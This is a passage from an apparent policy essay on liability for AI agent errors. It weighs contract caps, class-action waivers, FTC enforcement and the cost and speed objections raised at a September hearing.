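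Such a promise would be worth less if the same contract kept a $100 cap and a class-action waiver. It would still give regulators something to enforce, because breaking a public promise can be deceptive under the FTC Act. Breaking it could also support a breach of warranty claim under the AI LEAD Act. These legal risks give a cautious company a reason not to make such a promise. A provider competing on trust might make one anyway, much as American Express partly markets itself on covering incorrect purchases by agents.

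The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September are much vaguer. They make each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called them "morally binding", but someone who lost $3,000 could not sue a company for breaking them.

### The case against these reforms

The objection about cost is weakest for consumers' everyday losses. OpenAI already sells ChatGPT in Europe without a liability cap for consumers, at roughly the same pre-tax price. The objection is stronger for small providers. A startup that charges $20 a month could go bankrupt over a few deleted business archives, and its customers would then recover nothing. A law could permit a cap at some multiple of the yearly fee, or let business customers negotiate their own caps.

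Critics of class actions argue that lawyers profit while most customers get little. A 2019 FTC study found that in a typical consumer settlement requiring people to file a claim, only 9% did so. Judges could avoid much of this problem in AI cases by ordering automatic refunds, since providers know who was using the faulty agent and usually have a payment card on file. Weak claims brought to force a settlement are a harder problem. If a class of a million users sought fixed damages of $5,000 each, even a 2% chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $100 million, and many companies would settle. Legislators who restore class actions for agent errors should limit fixed damages or let judges reduce them.

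Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about speed, and Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both warned against falling behind China. A rule voiding these clauses would not require companies to get a licence or prior approval, so it should delay products less than the testing rules that Democrats on the committee favoured. It could still make a company hold back a risky feature, such as unsupervised payments, though liability is partly meant to have that effect. OpenAI left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and added them later. Privacy and competition rules are likelier reasons than contract law, but the delay is still an example of a company releasing an agent later where the rules are stricter.
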